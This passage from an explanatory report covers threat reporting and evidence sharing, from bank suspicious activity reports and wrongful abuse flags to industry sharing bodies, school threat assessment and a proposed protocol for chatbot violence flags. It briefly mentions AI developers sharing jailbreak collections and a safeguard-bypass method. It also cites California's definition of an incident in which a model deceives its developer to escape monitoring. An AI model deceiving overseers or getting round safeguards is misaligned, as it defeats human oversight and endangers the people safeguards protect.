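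Google's software had flagged the photos as possible abuse, and human review did not stop the report. Google later told the newspaper that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. Mark appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore his account. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his Google data, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but said he could do nothing about the account, and Google still refused to restore it.

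The reviewers failed because they had the same photos as the software and, like the software, didn't know that a nurse had asked for them. A second or third reviewer would probably have made the same mistake. Mark told Google this when he appealed, and the clinic could have confirmed it with his permission. Google could have asked for such evidence when a family photo had an innocent explanation, at least before closing the account for good. A rule requiring a company to reconsider its verdict when the police clear someone would also have helped.

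### Banks and the cost of silence

US banks and other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction above a certain size involves a crime. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which keeps them in a database that police can search. Firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

In the Bank Policy Institute's survey of large banks, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. This understates how many the police use, because investigators can read reports in the database without calling the bank. Defenders of the system cite a finding by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency. In more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution, at least one filing from a financial firm names the main suspect. Those filings include routine reports of large cash payments, and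 a filing may have contributed nothing to the case.

Both statistics can be right. The 4% is a rough measure of the reports' precision, and the 80% is closer to their recall. A system that reports very widely tends to have low precision and high recall.

Banks have good reason to report widely, because they can face large fines for failing to report and the law protects them from being sued by customers they report. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included not reporting suspicious transactions. Defensive reporting means filing a report to protect oneself rather than because it is likely to help the police.

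Suppose a report costs a bank 100 to prepare, and failing to report a real crime costs it 10,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The bank saves money by reporting whenever the probability of a crime is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. If regulators make the penalty ten times larger, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers.

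The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that penalties of this kind can leave the police knowing less. He argues that a bank's reports are informative only if it leaves some customers unreported. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that police can investigate 1,000 reports a year and cannot tell in advance which are real.

| | Careful reporting | Defensive reporting |
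|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Real crimes among them | 400 | 600 |
| Real crimes among the 1,000 investigated | 200 | 30 |

When banks report defensively, their reports cover 200 more crimes, but the police find 170 fewer. The loss would be smaller if the reports contained enough detail for police to sort them. Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them think before filing.

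US reforms so far are milder. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 told FinCEN to give firms more feedback and the Justice Department to send the Treasury yearly statistics on how investigators use the reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that a bank need not file a report just because a customer's cash payments are close to the $10,000 level that triggers a routine report, and that it need not document a decision not to file. The guidance makes it easier for banks not to report harmless activity, but it does not change the penalty for missing a crime, so they may go on reporting defensively.

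### Should AI companies file reports like a bank's?

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks AI companies should probably submit suspicious activity reports to federal investigators as banks do, according to SFist (2026). He argues that the police, not a company's executives, should decide whether a threat is credible. The Tumbler Ridge shooting gives this some support, because police had already visited the killer's home over her mental health and temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know this, and the police did not know about her chats.

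How much a legal duty increases the number of reports depends mainly on the penalty for failing to report. At its recent pace, OpenAI refers about 800 users a year to the police. If a legal duty raised that number about 12-fold, as it did for trafficking reports, OpenAI would file about 10,000 reports a year. At four hours of police work each, these would occupy about 20 full-time officers, which is a modest number if the reports prevent even one mass shooting. But if a company with 500 million users feared large fines and reported one user in 1,000, it would file 500,000 reports, mostly about people writing fiction or venting their anger, and occupy about 1,000 officers.

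Reports of violent chats would probably be of lower quality than those in either existing system. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and reviewers can compare it with known ones. A bank has usually checked its customer's identity and has a record of the transactions. A violent chat may break no law, there is no database of known plots to compare it with, and the user may have given a false name. Amazon's 1.1 million reports also show that a company can file many reports without telling the police anything useful. A law could reduce this problem by requiring each report to include the surrounding conversation, the login details and a reviewer's reasons for concern. Writing down those reasons would take time, which would discourage excessive reporting somewhat as Takáts's fee would.

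The bank model also fits American privacy law poorly. Banks must actively monitor their customers' transactions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank holds. Several appeals courts have since protected private emails and stored files, and they might protect chatbot conversations too. If a law ordered AI companies to search those conversations, the companies might count as government agents, and judges could throw out the evidence. The law on abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find, without requiring them to search. Under a similar rule for violence, a company could avoid having to report by looking less.

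Secrecy would add to the loss of privacy. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them, because that could warn criminals. If the same rule applied to reports about chats, a novelist might have a report in a police database for years and never get a chance to explain it. Mark at least found out that something was wrong when Google locked his account. The police could delete unconfirmed reports after a fixed time, but then they could not connect those reports with new ones.

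Feedback to companies is the easiest thing to improve. NCMEC publicly named Amazon's AI division, the dating app Grindr and xAI, along with nine other companies, after a year in which more than half the reports from these three gave too little information to locate the offence. It also noted that all three had improved significantly in early 2026. Public naming may not have caused the improvement, but it takes little effort to try.

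NCMEC can judge whether a report is complete, but only the police can find out whether it was right. The police could return a short code for each report from an AI company, such as "independent evidence found", "nothing found" or "not investigated". The last code is essential because a company that treated every uninvestigated report as a false alarm would train its detector to miss real threats.

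## How can companies, communities and authorities respond together?

Several organisations often hold different parts of the evidence about one threat. A chatbot company may have a person's conversation, a games platform their other account, the police a record of guns in their house, and a school the history of a feud. Arrangements for sharing this evidence differ in who sees it, who interprets it, who acts, and who is accountable for mistakes.

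### How companies warn one another

The most established arrangements deal with cyberattacks. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings from organisations of one kind, such as banks or hospitals, and shares them with the others. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) does this for American states, cities, counties and school districts. When one member faces an unfamiliar attack, the centre helps it and alerts the rest, according to the National Association of Counties article *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

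Members decide for themselves what to do with an alert, but some of the protection is automatic. Thousands of users rely on the centre's protective DNS, which blocks connections to web addresses known to be dangerous. Automatic blocking is fast, which matters when the same attack may reach the next county within the hour. One wrong entry on the blocklist would block a harmless website for every user at once, but the centre can quickly remove the entry.

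Mistakes about people are harder to undo. Lantern, run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, is a programme through which technology and financial companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. A company that finds an abuser on its service can share "signals", such as a link, an image's hash, a keyword or account details. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals that year, only 6,941 of them account details. The Tech Coalition requires a manual review before a company uploads a signal. Each recipient must then investigate on its own service before it acts, and Lantern never closes an account automatically.

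In one case, Meta shared signals about a man suspected of making and distributing abuse images. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 linked accounts whose payments would have been hard to recognise as suspicious without that context. It closed the accounts and reported them, and the police later made several arrests. The case shows how one company can find what another could not, though the Tech Coalition chose it to illustrate its success. Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern. The Tech Coalition does not say how many of those actions were mistakes.

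BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, warned that some companies might do the required review less diligently than others because they had fewer moderators. Some participants also told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to verify them.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items. Companies share no user data through the database. If a new upload matches a hash, the platform looks at the copy its user uploaded and applies its own rules, so it can keep a news report that contains a terrorist's video.

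That choice matters because about three-quarters of the database's behavioural labels are for glorifying terrorism, and whether content does that often depends on context. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes have any feedback. Nearly all of it agrees with the original label, but that is weak evidence that the other 98% are labelled correctly.

GIFCT also has a crisis protocol for attacks with an online element. If an attacker livestreams a killing, GIFCT's board formally decides to activate the protocol. GIFCT then notifies its members and the relevant governments, and members share hashes of the footage so that others can find copies. GIFCT and its members discussed 113 violent incidents in 2025 and activated the protocol for 14, two of which involved sharing hashes of an attacker's footage. The protocol limits the spread of a video after an attack has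 begun, so it cannot replace an earlier warning.

AI developers have a narrower arrangement, under which the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the shared information only for safety and security. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the forum to detect competitors who copy their models by harvesting their answers (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic,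 Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*).

| Arrangement | What members see | Must the recipient review it afresh? | Who acts and answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC | Attack details and advice | No, and some blocking is automatic | The member, or the centre for its blocking service |
| Lantern | Links, hashes, keywords, account details | Yes | The company that closes the account |
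| GIFCT | Labelled hashes | Yes, by its own rules | The company that removes the post |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Left to each developer | The developer that changes its safeguards |

None of the forum's three categories covers a user who plans to hurt people. If one AI company bans someone for describing a shooting, that person can move to a competitor, and this agreement gives the first company no way to warn the second. A version of Lantern for violent users would help, but it would also spread mistaken bans. A good model would be Lantern's rule for suspects who are children, under which companies must take extra care to verify the case and share the details only with the company directly concerned.

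### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a company wrongly identifies a man as an abuser and shares his details with ten other companies where he has accounts. If their reviewers judge the case independently and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless cases, as in the earlier worked example, he loses an average of 0.5 more accounts. If they defer to the first company as often as analysts in the Microsoft trial accepted wrong "malicious" verdicts (54% of the time), he loses about five. If the companies act automatically, he loses all ten. Under Lantern, someone could lose their payment accounts as well as their email because of a mistake like the one Google made about Mark, the father who took photos for a doctor.

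The later bans can then make the first one seem better justified. A sixth company may see that five others have closed the man's accounts and treat this as five separate pieces of evidence, although all five have the same source, like the five satellite warnings that Petrov received. Each signal should therefore include a record of its original source.

A company that reverses its verdict should also tell everyone who received the signal, because a recipient that doesn't know about the correction has no reason to reopen the account. Lantern's participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because the permitted storage time had run out. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a deleted signal, so it cannot tell from its own records which bans relied on that signal.

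### What government can add

A company that shares data about an attack may worry that customers will sue it or that regulators will accuse it of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. Congress has not passed a long-term renewal of the act because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any such renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

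The US cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice since September 2025, and Congress has revived it each time with a short extension (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. A defence bill passed by the House would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

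Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had seen little change in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The protection may therefore matter most to companies that do not yet share data. It covers cyber threats, so it would not help an AI company that wanted to warn a competitor about a violent user.

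The government can also check warnings before passing them on. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse set up in 2026, collects reports of software flaws found by AI, confirms the flaws and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The same work overwhelmed curl's small team. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 law.

Sharing centres need money as well as legal protection. Federal funding used to make MS-ISAC free for its members. The government cut $10 million, about half the centre's budget, in March 2025 and ended the rest that September, so the centre began charging fees. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reports that membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. The old budget came to only about $1,100 a year per member.

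The head of the nonprofit that runs the centre says its threat information is as good as before. This is plausible for large attacks but less so for small ones. If an attacker targets five of the original members, and each one that still belongs has a 25% chance of noticing and reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report falls from 76% before the departures to 32% after them. If the attacker targets 50, the chance is still about 98%. In either case, the towns that left will not receive the warning, and many of them are among the least able to pay for a replacement.

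Senator Mark Warner has proposed $50 million a year to make the service free again (MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*). Local governments can use some federal cybersecurity grants to pay their fees, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

### What AI developers must report

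Sharing is voluntary, but the law requires companies to report some incidents to the authorities. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

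These laws focus more on dangerous models than on dangerous users. California's definition includes a model that causes injury after its developer loses control of it, or one that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Although eight people died, OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar would almost certainly fall outside the law.

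A federal rule on cyberattacks, due in early 2027, will also set a 72-hour limit for reporting attacks, and a 24-hour limit for reporting ransom payments (National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*). The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. The federal rule sensibly addresses this by requiring a first report and then updates as the company learns more. The forum also points out that requiring companies to report does not give the receiving authority the capacity to act on the reports.

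Governments and companies improvise when they have no agreed process. On 12 June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a method of bypassing their safeguards that the company considered narrow, and access was restored 18 days later. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the lack of standard procedures and shared facts, and proposes a permanent centre where officials and AI companies would exchange information about threats.

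### Threat assessment in schools

Many American schools have teams that assess threats made by pupils. The best-studied method is the Virginia model, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed in 2001. A team usually includes a school leader, a counsellor or psychologist, and a police officer who works with the school. The team begins by interviewing the pupil and any witnesses, which an AI company's reviewer cannot do.

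The team first decides whether the threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke or an angry remark that the pupil does not mean, and an explanation or apology can end the case. A substantive threat involves a continuing intent to hurt someone, so the team warns the intended victim and acts to protect them. For the most serious threats, it also arranges a mental health evaluation and a police investigation, then writes a safety plan. The joke about Mexicans that led police to arrest a 13-year-old in Tennessee would probably have counted as transient.

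In the first field test, teams in 35 schools handled 188 threats and resolved about 70% as transient. They expelled three pupils, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out a threat. With only 188 cases, however, that result is consistent with up to 1.6% of such threats being carried out.

A randomised trial published by Cornell, Allen and Fan in 2012 compared 40 schools, half of which had received the training, and followed 201 pupils who had made threats. Pupils in the trained schools had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. This is good evidence that the method leads to milder and more helpful responses. The trial was far too small to show whether the method prevents shootings, and its researchers included the method's main developer.

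### Channel panels and the Southport attacker

Britain has a similar system for people who might become terrorists. Teachers, doctors and others can refer someone to Prevent, the government's counter-terrorism programme. Police officers check the referral and may pass it to a Channel panel. The local council chairs the panel, where police, schools, health services and social workers compare what they know. The panel can offer a mentor or other support, but the person has to consent. Prevent received 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024, and panels took on 512, or about 7%. The next year, referrals rose to 8,778.

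On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. His schools had referred him to Prevent three times. The first referral, in December 2019, followed searches about school shootings. The second, in February 2021, concerned social media posts about the former Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. The third, in April 2021, came after he had looked at material on a terrorist attack in London. Officers closed all three without sending him to a panel.

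The government and counter-terrorism police reviewed these decisions, and ministers published the findings in February 2025. The reviewers concluded that officers had focused too much on his lack of a clear ideology, and too little on his grievances, his complex needs and the combined significance of the repeated referrals. They also found a misspelt name in the records, which may have hidden an earlier referral. They judged that a Channel panel should have managed his case.

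A panel might still have failed, because he could have refused its help and the attack came more than three years after the last referral. But its members would have seen his violence at school, his searches and his family's difficulties together. A rule that anyone referred a second time goes to a panel would have sent him to one in February 2021, without requiring better judgement. The rule would also add to the panels' workload, so councils would need money for it.

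### A protocol for one flagged threat

Suppose a 16-year-old boy tells a chatbot over several evenings that he wants to stab a classmate, and he names his school. A detector flags the conversation. The protocol below combines features that have worked elsewhere with remedies for known failures. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so the deadlines are starting points.

| Time after the flag | What happens | Who decides |
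|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A reviewer reads the conversation and any earlier flags | AI company |
| 4 hours | The company sends the case to a national police desk, which phones the local force | AI company |
| 24 hours | An officer checks police records, talks to the school and visits the family if necessary | Local police |
| 3 working days | The school's threat assessment team meets and agrees a plan | Team leader |
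| 30 days | The police send the outcome to the company | Local police |

If the boy says he will do it tomorrow morning, the company phones the police at once and sends the file afterwards. An eight-day relay like the one in the South Korean case would be far too slow.

Each organisation needs one contact point staffed at all hours, and a deputy who takes over if nobody acknowledges the case within 30 minutes. The deputy is meant to prevent a delay like the 58-hour one at Capita. Alerting many people instead would make the case harder to cancel.

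The company should pass the case on if a trained reviewer can give a specific reason to think that the boy may seriously hurt someone. It should not require a date, a weapon or an ideology. OpenAI required signs of imminent planning, which excluded an attack eight months away, and the Southport referrals were closed partly because of the search for an ideology. The company should refer a second flag for violence to the police unless the reviewer has a harmless explanation for both flags.

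This low standard is reasonable only if the first response is a quiet check. The police should have evidence from outside the chat before they arrest the boy, just as Detroit now requires evidence beyond a face recognition match before an arrest. In an emergency they may have to act sooner, but they should still look for the danger before drawing their weapons.

The file should contain:

- the relevant conversation in full, including the chatbot's replies
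- the reviewer's reasons and doubts, in the reviewer's own words
- the account's contact details, login locations and earlier flags
- how sure the company is that the account holder wrote the messages
- a statement of what nobody has yet verified

Including login locations would fill a common gap in CyberTipline reports. The report in Baltimore County sounded more certain at each step, and writing down doubts should prevent that here. The police should match records by phone number and date of birth as well as name, since a misspelling may have hidden one of the Southport referrals. The school team needs only the passages about the threat and the results of the police check, so its files should not include the boy's other conversations.

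The company, the police desk and the team leader can each withdraw their own part of the case if they learn that it is a hoax or a mistake. Everyone who received the case must acknowledge the withdrawal, and whoever sends armed officers must first check whether the case is still active. These steps would probably have stopped the police response in Baltimore County.

Police should not delete the record as soon as they cancel the response. The first two Southport referrals were 14 months apart, so a force that deleted unconfirmed cases after a year would have lost the first before the second arrived. Keeping the record for two years seems a fair compromise with the boy's privacy, provided it clearly states that the police found nothing and only staff who assess threats can see it.

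The police should send the company a short outcome code, as suggested earlier for bulk reports. Otherwise the company's database of past cases could end up with feedback on very few entries, like GIFCT's. The school should also report any later threat, because a case that looked harmless after 30 days may look different after a year.

Once the check is over, the company should tell the boy and his parents about the referral, unless this would put someone in danger. They can appeal to an employee who did not make the original decision and will accept outside evidence, such as a drama teacher's confirmation that the boy was writing a play. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after the police cleared him. If the appeal succeeds, the company must restore the account and withdraw anything it has shared with other companies, and the police must correct their record.

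The company answers for what it sends or dismisses, the police for any use of force, and the team leader for closing the case. An outside auditor, such as a data protection regulator working with a police inspectorate, should check all three every year. By the sampling rule given earlier, about 300 closed cases would be enough to detect an error rate of 1%. The sample should include conversations that the company never sent to the police, and the auditor should add invented cases with known answers, in case the reviewers and the auditor make the same mistakes.
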